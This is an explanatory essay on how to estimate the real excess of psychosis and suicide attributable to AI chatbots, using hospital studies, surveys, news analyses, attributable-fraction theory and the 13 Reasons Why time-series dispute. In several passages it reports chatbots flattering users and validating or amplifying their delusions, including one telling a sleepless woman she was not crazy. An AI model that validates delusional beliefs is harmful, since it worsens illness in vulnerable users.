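The second search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, began after clinicians there saw more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched for AI-related words and kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. This left 73 of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters read these patients' notes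 and sorted the patients into three groups. Lishchuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine N+1, reports the share of each group that was in a first psychotic episode.

| Group at Vanderbilt | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (chatbot use made symptoms worse) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

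The 28 patients with AI psychosis are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, but most of those people came for other reasons, such as depression. If one in twenty had a psychotic disorder, the share among patients with such a disorder would be about 0.26%, or twenty times higher. Vanderbilt's rate is probably higher than a typical hospital's because its clinicians had already noticed a cluster, and hospitals where nobody has noticed one are less likely to search for cases. However, the count misses patients whose chatbot use wasn't recorded, which lowers the rate.

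Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is about one every six weeks for the entire medical centre. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading press coverage of AI psychosis, but Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that it never came. A psychiatrist with a few hundred patients could easily see no cases, so his experience is compatible with both Vanderbilt's and a small excess across the country.

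The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case. In 18 of the 28 cases it was an "amplifier", which reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. In six it was the "object" of the delusions, and in three it was a "catalyst", which set off new symptoms in someone previously well. Most of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery.

Eleven of the 28 people had been psychotic before, so an estimate of incidence could count at most 17 of the recognised cases as new illness due to a chatbot. The number might be as low as three if only the catalyst cases count.

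Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but age could also explain much of the difference. Lishchuk reports that the AI psychosis group was significantly younger than the others, and young adults both use chatbots more and have more first episodes. Doctors also tend to take a longer history from a new patient, so they may discover more chatbot use. Only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode, which weakens this last explanation because a longer history should uncover neutral use too. However, few doctors would record that a patient had asked ChatGPT for a recipe. The groups are too small to show which explanation is right, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

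### Delusions about AI in people who don't use it

Delusions have long included new technology. Patients in earlier decades believed that radios, televisions or microchips were controlling them, but this did not mean that these devices caused psychosis. Caldwell and Ho (2025) note in the case report *Machine madness* that delusions often reflect the themes of the surrounding society and that AI now dominates public attention.

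In the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it, AI probably gave the illness its subject without causing it. A man who in 2005 would have believed that spies were watching him through his television may now believe that they are watching him through ChatGPT. His case adds one to a count of psychosis "linked to AI" without changing the number of people with psychosis. If the Vanderbilt team had counted these patients, its total would have doubled to 56.

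When almost everyone uses chatbots, it is harder to recognise when a patient's chatbot use and delusions about AI are coincidental. Suppose that half of psychotic patients use chatbots, and that using one has no effect on whether their delusions feature AI. There would be about one user with delusions about AI for every non-user with them, and a doctor could easily mistake any of these users for a case of AI psychosis. If 95% of patients used chatbots, there would be about 19 such users for every non-user.

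Bergson and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for evidence that chatbot use had made symptoms worse, but they could not remove it, particularly for the six patients whose delusions were about the chatbot. The group without documented use may also include some users, because a patient's record might not mention chatbots if the doctor never asked about them.

### Asking people about their friends

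Hospital records miss anyone who never sees a psychiatrist. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to count such people in 2025 by surveying his readers. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and 1.7% said yes. He did not tell them the subject beforehand, so that people with a story about it would not be especially likely to take part. His post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* converts the answers into a yearly incidence as follows.

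| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 4,156 | Survey |
| People close to each respondent | 150 | Assumed: 100 closest friends plus 50 relatives and colleagues |
| People covered | 623,400 | 4,156 × 150 |
| Cases | 77 | Survey |
| Share affected | 1 in 8,000 | 77 / 623,400 |
| Yearly incidence, loose definition | 1 in 10,000 | Rounded, assuming that the cases arose in about a year |
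| Cases meeting the strict definition | 6 of 60 | Alexander's coding of respondents' descriptions |
| Yearly incidence, strict definition | 1 in 100,000 | One tenth of the loose figure |

Of the 60 people whose cases Alexander could classify, 19 had a psychotic illness before they used AI and 19 had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal. Only six had no known risk factors and had become fully psychotic, and theirs are the cases that meet the strict definition.

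Neither definition gives the rate of new psychotic illness. The loose one includes people who were already ill and others who never became psychotic, while the strict one leaves out people with risk factors, in whom a chatbot would be most likely to trigger psychosis. Counting the 19 people with risk factors as well as the six without gives a rate of about 1 in 20,000 a year.

Alexander tested the assumption that each respondent has 150 contacts by asking how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied a rate of 1.2% for Michaels, compared with a true rate of 1.3% in the United States, and 0.3% for identical twins, compared with 0.4%. This suggests that respondents can count their acquaintances fairly well. But a friend can hide a psychotic episode more easily than a name. If respondents would have heard about an episode in only 50 of their 150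 contacts, the true rate would be three times the estimate. If the cases had built up over two years instead of one, the true rate would be half the estimate.

The strict figure rests on six cases, so chance alone makes any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 200,000 compatible with the data. Alexander offered his numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates when nobody else had tried to produce any, and they are reasonable as such. However, they estimate how often people suspect AI psychosis in someone they know, and the survey cannot show how many of the 77 would have fallen ill without a chatbot.

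### News reports, incident databases and publicity

Journalists choose cases partly for their shock value. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about psychiatric harm, published between September 2025 and January 2026. The articles described only 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a death by suicide. In the Danish hospital records, only 6 of 38 patients had suicidality or self-harm, and delusions were more common.

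The difference is weak evidence of which harm is more common among chatbot users. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits. A lawsuit gives reporters documents and people to interview, which they don't get when a family quietly takes a relative to hospital. Percentages based on articles also give extra weight to famous cases, since a death covered by eight newspapers counts eight times. Only one of 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation.

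Incident databases collect such reports, but a single entry can cover almost any number of people. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of a mental health crisis, while another entry covers the death of one 16-year-old. The OECD runs a similar monitor, which lists the Danish hospital study as an incident. The OECD's entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation stating that chatbot use "directly led" to harm, although the Danish researchers say that their data are not evidence of a causal effect. Adding up entries from several databases would also count some people twice.

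Support groups hear from people whose cases journalists don't report. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports that people sent to one such group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports involved delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The paper presents these findings as an early warning that cannot show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

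The content of the reports also varies greatly with who wrote them. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the 90 accounts by relatives, friends and others. The form for this second group had no question about earlier diagnoses. Their accounts were also 27 percentage points more likely to suggest a new mental illness. A researcher who read only these accounts could easily conclude that chatbots mostly make healthy people ill. Even the clinicians who read all the reports often disagreed about whether an illness was new.

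Publicity also changes these numbers by encouraging people to report cases and doctors to ask about them. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* describes a psychiatrist who had never treated a case but had started asking his patients about chatbots. In Denmark, notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff (reported in Aarhus University's *New research*).

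A hypothetical clinic shows how much recorded cases can rise when doctors ask about chatbots more often. Each year the clinic sees 400 patients with psychosis, half of whom have discussed their delusions with a chatbot. In the first year its doctors ask 5% of patients about this and record 10 cases. After a series of newspaper stories, they ask 60% and record 120. Recorded cases have risen twelvefold, though neither the patients' illnesses nor their use of chatbots has changed.

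One possible check is to compare how fast doctors' notes about harmful and harmless chatbot use have increased, since greater general awareness should raise both. But newspaper stories about AI psychosis mainly prompt doctors to look for harm, so notes about harm could increase faster even if harm itself did not. Asking every patient the same question from a fixed date would be much more reliable.

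### Cases a chatbot helped to cause and cases that are excess

Even if every doctor asked patients about chatbots and always judged correctly whether one had contributed to a patient's illness, the number of cases doctors attributed to chatbots could be much larger than the excess.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish etiologic cases, in which the exposure helped to cause the disease, from excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. All excess cases are etiologic. But if the exposure made someone ill in March who would otherwise have fallen ill in October, that person is an etiologic case but not an excess case for that year.

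The main example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over twenty years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six more than the 18 expected without the radiation. The radiation may have caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it harmed all 24 men. Without it, the six who fell ill in the last five years would have stayed healthy until after the study ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later within it. Both explanations fit the same data, and studying more soldiers would not show which is right. That would require knowing how radiation causes leukaemia.

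For the same reason, even if a psychiatrist reads patients' notes and correctly counts how many patients a chatbot harmed, that count is not enough to work out the excess.

In the next example, all the details are assumed. Ten chatbot users become psychotic for the first time during one calendar year.

| Patients | When they fell ill | When they would have fallen ill without the chatbot | Did it help to cause the episode? | Excess case that year? |
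|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | March and June | Never | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | February to May | September to November | Yes | No |
| 4 | Various months | The same time | No | No |

A perfectly informed doctor would correctly attribute six of the ten cases to the chatbot. Without the chatbot, though, eight of the ten people would still have become psychotic during the year, so the excess is two. If the chatbot also persuaded another person, whom the doctor would never meet, to get help early enough to stay well, the net excess would fall to one.

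The excess also depends on the period counted. By the end of June, all six patients whom the chatbot affected have fallen ill, and none of them would have done so by then without it, so the excess for the first half of the year is six. In the autumn there are four fewer new cases than there would have been without the chatbot, so the excess for the full year is two. A researcher who stopped counting in June would report three times the full-year excess.

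The four earlier episodes still matter. Six extra months of health could let a student finish a degree or a family notice the warning signs. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the healthy time lost. For the four patients in the example, this might be about two years in total, which a yearly count of excess cases would leave out.

Severity is another complication, and the one that matters most at Vanderbilt. Greenland and Robins assume that an exposure makes disease happen sooner, and they set aside exposures that make it worse without changing when it begins. Many of the 18 "amplifier" cases may be of this second kind. If a man already believed that his neighbours were spying on him, and a chatbot agreed until he ended up in hospital, the chatbot may have done him great harm and added a hospital admission without adding a new case of psychosis. Researchers looking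 for this kind of harm should therefore count admissions or days in hospital as well as new diagnoses.

Case reports rarely contain enough information to tell these possibilities apart. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional while using a chatbot. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she hoped that it could digitally resurrect her dead brother. She had also gone several nights without sleep. The chatbot told her that she was not crazy, which is unlikely to have helped, but nobody can say whether she would have become ill that month, a year later or never if it had told her to sleep instead. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several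 interacting factors and not the primary cause. Even if they are right, the drugs might have made the patient psychotic that week without the chatbot.

Counting attributed cases would be enough if the harm never occurred without the exposure. Greenland and Robins give the example of food poisoning, where a particular contaminated meal may be a necessary cause of every case in an outbreak. But psychosis has many other causes. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, 47 of the 102 people with delusions believed that AI was conscious. That subject is distinctive, but some of these people might have developed a different delusion if chatbots did not exist.

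### Cases that nobody recognises

Counts of attributed cases can also be far too low. Suppose a clinic would normally see 90 new patients with psychosis a year, and chatbots raise the number to 100. If its doctors ask one patient in ten about chatbots, they will probably recognise only one of the ten extra cases. They might reasonably report that AI psychosis is very rare, even though it accounts for a tenth of their new patients.

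Patients may not reveal much even when doctors ask about chatbots. Morrin and colleagues point out that people in an acute episode often lack insight into their delusions, so they may see no reason to report a chatbot that agreed with them. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, some patients admit to using a chatbot but do not disclose what they told it. After a suicide, the family may not be able to unlock the person's phone to check their chats.

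Some harm might also occur without any suspicious conversation. If a student stayed up until four every morning chatting with a chatbot about films and then had a manic episode, the doctor would probably attribute the episode to sleep loss, and the chat log would contain nothing alarming. Yet if the student would have slept normally without the chatbot, this could be an excess case.

Both errors can occur at once. The first section assumed a population of 100 million adults, of whom 60 million use chatbots. About 16,800 of these users become psychotic each year, and about 800 of those cases are excess. Suppose that doctors recognise 10% of the excess cases and also attribute 1% of the other 16,000 to AI, because the patient had talked to a chatbot or had delusions about one. They would report 80 excess cases and 160 others. The total of 240 would be less than a third of the true excess, and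 two thirds of the patients counted would have become psychotic that year anyway.

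## Estimating how many cases would have occurred anyway

Researchers can estimate excess cases without determining which patients a chatbot harmed. They count every new case among exposed people, whatever its cause, and compare the total with the number they would expect if the exposure had no effect. Vaccine safety specialists call this observed-versus-expected analysis. When a vaccination campaign reaches millions of people in a few weeks, some will coincidentally fall ill soon after the injection. Some chatbot users will likewise become psychotic soon after a conversation that did not cause their illness.

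The expected number comes from a single multiplication:

expected cases = baseline incidence × person-time

As countries prepared to vaccinate against swine flu, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009) worked through several examples in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*. One was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that had become more common after a 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. About 1.87 people per 100,000 develop it each year in the UK. Ten million people followed for six weeks contribute about 1.15 million person-years, so about 21.5 of them would develop the syndrome even if the vaccine were harmless.

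The real count would differ from 21.5 by chance. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Here the standard deviation is about 4.6. In about 95% of such campaigns, doctors would find between 13 and 31 cases.

Suppose they found 40 cases, a number invented for this example. The 95% Poisson interval for that count is about 29 to 54. Dividing the count and its interval by the 21.5 expected cases gives a ratio of 1.9, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.5. The excess would be 18.5 cases, which chance would be unlikely to explain.

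That interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the baseline, which can be much larger. Among men aged 65 and over, the yearly incidence of the syndrome and related disorders was 4.57 per 100,000 in the UK and 10.13 in Finland. Ten million vaccinated men of that age would be expected to have 53 cases in six weeks at the British rate and 116 at the Finnish rate. An observed count of 80 would be well above the first figure and well below the second. The Finnish rate may be higher partly because nobody had checked the diagnoses in the hospital database. When reviewers read the charts behind another set of automated records, they confirmed only 14% of the cases as definite and rejected 31%. A count of confirmed cases should therefore be compared with a baseline that also includes only confirmed cases.

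The observed count also has to be complete. In 2006 Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign after four patients, all old and seriously ill, died within 24 hours of an injection. Later analysis suggested that about 20 such deaths would occur by chance. The reported count was presumably lower because officials heard only about the deaths that someone connected with the vaccine, so the difference does not show that the vaccine saved lives.

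Even careful comparisons of this kind raise many false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* reports that unadjusted comparisons missed fewer than 10% of real effects but wrongly flagged harmless vaccines up to 100% of the time in some scenarios. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the baseline around an ordinary healthcare visit, lowered the false alarm rate to about 50%. The method is good for deciding what to investigate, but a stronger design needs to confirm any excess it finds.

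### Coincidental psychosis among ChatGPT users

At a rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years, the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 would have about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week, even if AI had no effect.

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) derived the rate by pooling 44 estimates from 27 publications. Chance variation in a total of 213,000 cases is only about 900 either way. The uncertainty in the pooled rate is much larger. Its 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7 corresponds to 176,000 to 254,000 cases.

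Incidence varies by place even more than that range suggests. The lowest estimate was 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, and the highest was 90.0 in an American study. At the first rate, 800 million users would have about 50,000 new cases a year, and at the second, more than 700,000. Of the studies that met the review's criteria, 79% came from Europe, 6% from Asia and 1% from Africa, so applying the average to ChatGPT's users worldwide is largely guesswork.

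Age matters almost as much. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, by Jongsma and colleagues, covers 2,774 people with a first psychotic episode in parts of five European countries and Brazil. Incidence was 44.2 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. If we assume a quarter of the 800 million users are aged 18 to 24, that group alone would have about 88,000 new cases a year at the study's rate. The review covered people aged 18 to 64, so its average does not apply to teenagers under 18.

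ChatGPT's users are younger than average, which raises their expected incidence. They may also be richer and more often employed, which probably lowers it. Estimating the expected number of cases among users therefore requires baseline rates for people of the same age, sex and country. Even then, the estimate would miss differences that censuses don't record, such as loneliness.

Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, used a similar argument against news stories about people who thought a chatbot was God. Masley very roughly estimated that one person in 444 is prone to religious delusions, or 2.25 million of a billion weekly chatbot users, and compared this with an assumed 10,000 people who believed their chatbot was divine. ChatGPT's user base had also roughly doubled that spring, so the number of such stories should have doubled too.

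Masley is right that thousands of deluded users would be unsurprising and that growth in cases should be compared with growth in users. But the 2.25 million figure measures prevalence, not new episodes. A large expected number of cases also isn't evidence of safety, because the calculation would give the same result if chatbots had triggered all 10,000 delusions, since a trigger would be most likely to work in vulnerable people.

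To complete the comparison, researchers need a count of all new cases of psychotic disorder among ChatGPT users, but nobody has published one. The few hundred cases that doctors, relatives and journalists have attributed to chatbots can't replace that count, for the same reason that the four deaths in Israel couldn't replace a full count there.

### Altman's estimate of suicides among users

In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that perhaps 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT and then died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that he started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of the people who died were ChatGPT users. The 10% was roughly the share of the world's population that talks to ChatGPT, according to Madhyamam Online's *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users*, and was not measured among people who had died.

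Altman's arithmetic is roughly right. The World Health Organization estimates about 720,000 suicides a year, or 13,800 a week, and a tenth of that is 1,380. The formula for expected cases gives the same answer: 720,000 deaths among 8 billion people is 9 per 100,000 person-years, and at that rate 800 million users would have 72,000 deaths a year, or 1,380 a week. Altman had in effect calculated how many users would die by suicide if ChatGPT made no difference and its users were typical of the world population.

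The users are not typical, and suicide rates vary a great deal. Monthly American figures in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) imply yearly rates from 2013 to early 2017 of 4.2 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 17, 14.6 at ages 18 to 29 and 18.0 at ages 30 to 64. If all 800 million users had the youngest group's rate, we would expect about 640 deaths a week, compared with about 2,800 at the oldest group's rate.

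Some news reports misinterpreted the number. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* said that up to 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before taking their own lives. But the calculation doesn't depend on what people discussed, so it would include someone who asked only for help with a spreadsheet and died later that week.

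The estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate. Altman used no data about deaths among users, so the result would be 1,500 whether ChatGPT caused deaths, prevented them or did neither. Comparing it with the expected number would be circular. To get an observed count, coroners or researchers would have to find out which of the dead had used ChatGPT. They would then have to compare the dead with living people of the same age and country to estimate any effect.

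The figure does show that many users will die each week whatever the product's effect, so journalists and lawyers will have many cases to discover. It also gives a rough idea of how many people a better response might reach. Altman made this second point when he said that OpenAI "probably didn't save their lives" and might have been more proactive.

### What moves a baseline

To estimate whether the incidence of psychotic disorders has risen since chatbots appeared, researchers often have to use earlier years as a baseline, but incidence was already changing then. *Disparities in the incidence and prevalence of psychotic disorders* reports South Korean trends from 2008 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed. Incidence fell by an average of 2.8% a year among men without disabilities, or about 23% over nine years, and rose by an average of 1.0% a year among men with disabilities, or about 9% over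 the same period.

The pandemic makes it especially hard to choose which years to use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the years just before it include lockdowns, which may have triggered some illnesses and delayed the diagnosis of others. Suppose a region normally has 100 new patients a year, but its clinics saw 90 in 2020, 100 in 2021 and 110 in 2022 as people returned to their doctors. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 130 patients in 2024. If chatbots raised the true number from 100 to 110 that year, the region would appear to have 20 fewer cases than expected. Using 2017 to 2019 would avoid the pandemic's distortions but require a longer projection.

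If stronger cannabis became popular among young adults, psychosis might increase in the age group that uses chatbots most, and the increase could be wrongly attributed to chatbots. A change in how doctors diagnose psychosis could also produce a false excess. Jongsma and colleagues' figure of 26.6 leaves out psychosis that doctors attribute to drugs, so a rate measured the same way would rise if doctors began to diagnose schizophrenia in patients whose episodes they would once have recorded as drug-induced.

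Access to care affects recorded incidence because most studies count people who reach a doctor. A new clinic for early psychosis will find patients who would otherwise not have sought care. The counting method can also make a large difference. For psychotic disorders other than those linked to mania or depression, Jongsma and colleagues found a pooled incidence of 17.4 per 100,000 in studies of first contact with particular services and 90.9 in registers covering whole populations. Part of that gap reflects where the studies took place, but a country's recorded incidence could still multiply if it switched from the first method to the second, even with no change in illness.

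Seasonal patterns can mislead anyone who compares one month with the next. American youth suicides are highest in spring and autumn and lowest in summer, so a product released in March could appear harmful in May and safe in July. Reporting delays make the counts for the latest months too low. If suicides rose by 5% but coroners had not yet ruled on 10% of the deaths, the published figures would show a fall of about 5.5%.

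### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series deals with some of these problems by projecting the trend before an event and comparing later counts with the projection. A common version fits this equation to monthly data:

log(rate) = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event × after + seasonal terms

Here "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from the event onwards, b is the earlier trend, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in slope. The rate ratio for the jump is e^c, so c = 0.25 means an increase of about 28%. Monthly counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so analysts widen the intervals.

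The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in the same shape, that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time, and that officials kept recording cases in the same way. Analysts should decide in advance when they expect the effect to appear, because they will usually find an unusual month if they search enough months. They can partly check for other events with a control outcome, which the event being studied should not affect but which responds to similar social conditions.

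The debate over the Netflix drama *13 Reasons Why* shows how hard it is to satisfy these assumptions. In the series, a teenage girl dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Netflix released all 13 episodes nationwide on 31 March 2017, so researchers had no unexposed part of the United States to use for comparison.

### The "13 Reasons Why" dispute

Bridge and colleagues analysed monthly suicides from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than expected from the earlier trend and the season (95% interval 9% to 53%), and was the highest monthly rate in the five years. They found no significant rise in older groups. They used homicides among people aged 10 to 17 as a control, and these hardly changed (rate ratio 1.01), so a general rise in violent deaths is an unlikely explanation.

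The team had predicted that girls would be most affected, because the main character is a girl. But the rise was 35% in boys and a statistically insignificant 15% in girls. The interval for girls runs from an 11% fall to a 50% rise, so the data can't show a real difference between the sexes.

Using a separate forecasting method, the team estimated 195 additional deaths between April and December, with an interval from 168 to 222. That interval is too narrow. It has the width of a Poisson interval for a count of 195, but 195 is the difference between about 1,346 observed deaths and 1,151 forecast ones. Chance variation in the observed total alone gives an interval of roughly 123 to 267 (about 72 either way), before allowing for any error in the forecast.

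Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used more years of data, from 1999 to 2017, and a model in which each month's number of suicides depends partly on previous months and on the same season in earlier years. They treated April to June as the exposure period because discussion of the show on Twitter and Instagram peaked in April and had almost stopped by the end of June. They estimated 94 excess suicides (interval 39 to 150) at ages 10 to 19, an increase of 13.3%. In separate models, the increase was 12.4% for boys and young men and 21.7% for girls and young women. Like Bridge and colleagues, they found no significant rise among older people.

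Both teams found a rise in youth suicide, but they disagreed about which sex it affected more. The two results aren't independent replications, because both teams used the same national death records for 2017. Anything else unusual about that spring would affect both. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues mention that in late April the rapper Logic released a song whose title was the number of the national suicide helpline. Calls to the helpline rose by about a third, which might have prevented some deaths and hidden part of any harm from the series.

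*Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) fitted a curved trend to the same monthly data for boys, then removed both that trend and the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. April was still high by 0.173 suicides per 100,000 boys, more than a third of their average monthly rate before the release. But March was just as high, although the series was available on only one day that month. Romer found no increase over the three months after the release. For girls, Romer found a small April rise that chance could explain.

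In reply, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues wrote in *Formal Comment* (2020) that they had already accounted for trend and season, and that Romer had reproduced their April finding for boys. They attributed the March rise to trailers, which Netflix had shown from the start of that month. Romer answered that Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before the release, and that a trailer was unlikely to have as large an effect as the series. Romer's argument seems stronger, because it is hard to see why a trailer would lead to as many deaths as thirteen hours of drama.

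The disagreement over the remaining months is mainly about the trend in youth suicide, which had been rising for years. Romer notes that the rate for young men aged 15 to 19 was 20% higher in 2017 than in 2016. In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), Romer points out that Bridge and colleagues' forecasting method projects a straight line, so it would underestimate deaths if the increase was accelerating.

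A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Bridge and colleagues' figures give an average of 116.3 deaths a month before the release and an underlying increase of 0.5% a month (interval 0.3% to 0.8%). The midpoint of the nine months after the release came 30 months after the midpoint of the earlier period. The next table applies different rates of increase over those 30 months. It ignores seasonal variation, and its totals are illustrations rather than published results.

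| Monthly increase carried forward | Expected deaths, April–December 2017 | Excess over expected (1,346 observed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,047 | 299 |
| 0.3% | 1,145 | 201 |
| 0.5% | 1,216 | 130 |
| 0.8% | 1,329 | 17 |

All three rising trends are compatible with the pre-release data, but the estimated excess ranges from 17 to 201 deaths depending on which one is used. Bridge and colleagues' forecast of 1,151 is close to the row for 0.3%. This supports Romer's complaint that the forecast was too flat, though the drop in youth suicides during summer could also have lowered it.

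Romer's method has the opposite weakness. Romer fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series had caused deaths throughout 2017, they would have bent the end of the curve upwards, and Romer would have subtracted some of the harm as part of the trend. A sudden jump in April would mostly remain after the subtraction, but a sustained rise might not. So Romer's failure to find an effect after April is weaker evidence than it first appears.

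Seasonality later became part of the dispute. In 2020 Romer saw no seasonal cycle in the monthly figures after removing the trend. Two years later Romer analysed weekly deaths from 2013 to 2018 and concluded that the usual spring increase explained the apparent effect, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Romer is research director. Suicides among adolescents and young men up to 24 followed the school year and fell in summer, while suicides among people aged 25 to 29 rose in summer. Both original teams had also included seasonal terms, so the disagreement is about how large a spring rise to expect in 2017.

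*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series and concluded that none could establish a causal relationship. One of those studies found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in Ontario over nine months, an increase of 18%. The rise was about as large for people in their twenties as for teenagers, whereas neither American team found a significant rise among people in their twenties. The series may have affected people in their twenties in Ontario but not in the United States, or something else may have raised suicides in Ontario.

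Every analysis of the monthly data finds a high number of deaths among boys in April, but the cause and the number of deaths over the rest of the year remain uncertain. The uncertainty would be greater for chatbots. People discovered *13 Reasons Why* within weeks, and 84% of the Twitter users who posted about it between April and June first did so in April. Chatbot use has spread over several years, so any harm that grew with it would appear as a gradual steepening of the trend. Researchers who project a straight line might attribute to AI an increase that was already under way, while those who fit a flexible curve might remove AI's effect along with the underlying trend. If a product reaches one place later than another, researchers can use the place that doesn't have it yet to estimate how the trend would have continued.

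## What flat national statistics can and cannot rule out

Without an unexposed place to compare with, a tempting shortcut is to ask whether national totals have gone up. The argument runs like this:

1. The use of AI chatbots rose steeply after 2022.
2. If chatbots caused much harm, national rates of suicide and psychosis would have risen too.
3. Those rates did not rise.
4. Therefore chatbots cause little harm.

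If any contact with a chatbot counts as exposure, exposure certainly rose steeply. ChatGPT had no users before November 2022 and 700 million by July 2025, according to *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. But if only long, emotional conversations are dangerous, far fewer people have been exposed.

A large effect on a small group hardly changes a national rate. Suppose chatbots double the risk of suicide for 1% of Americans, whose risk was previously average, and have no effect on anyone else. The national total would rise by 1%, or about 490 deaths a year.

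### What the official figures show

The American suicide rate was changing long before ChatGPT's release. It rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, fell 5% by 2020 and climbed back to 14.3 per 100,000 in 2022, according to *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2025). It then fell to 14.1 in 2023 and 13.7 in 2024. These rates are age-adjusted.

The table's counts of American suicide deaths come from KFF's *Suicide Deaths* for 2022, Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%* for 2023, and Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson's *Mortality in the United States* (2026) for its last two years. The rates for England and Wales come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and, for 2022 and 2023, from Nursing in Practice's *Suicide rates highest seen in 25 years, official figures show* (2024).

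| Year | Suicides in the United States | Suicides registered in England and Wales, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49,476 | 10.7 |
| 2023 | 49,316 | 11.4 |
| 2024 | 48,824 | 11.4 |
| 2025 | 48,789 (provisional) | 11.3 |

The American figure for 2025 covers death records that officials had processed by 10 May 2026. Final figures usually appear about 11 months after the year ends. The revision will probably be small. The provisional count for 2022, 49,449, was only 27 below the final count.

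Delays are a much bigger problem in England and Wales, where officials cannot register a suicide until a coroner has held an inquest. For suicides registered in 2025, the median delay was 188 days in England and 249 in Wales. Many of the deaths registered in any year therefore happened the year before.

ONS also counts suicides by year of death, including all those registered within 18 months of the end of that year. By that measure there were 5,626 in 2024, or 10.4 per 100,000, and the rate has been fairly stable since 2018. The 2024 figure relies partly on provisional registrations from 2026. When ONS used only registrations up to the end of 2025, suicide appeared to have fallen in 2024, but most of the fall disappeared when the 2026 registrations were added.

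Counting deaths by date of registration and by date of death can produce opposite trends. Between 2023 and 2024, the Welsh rate rose from 13.9 to 15.7 by date of registration but fell from 13.9 to 11.8 by date of death. Someone could therefore choose a series to support either blaming chatbots or clearing them.

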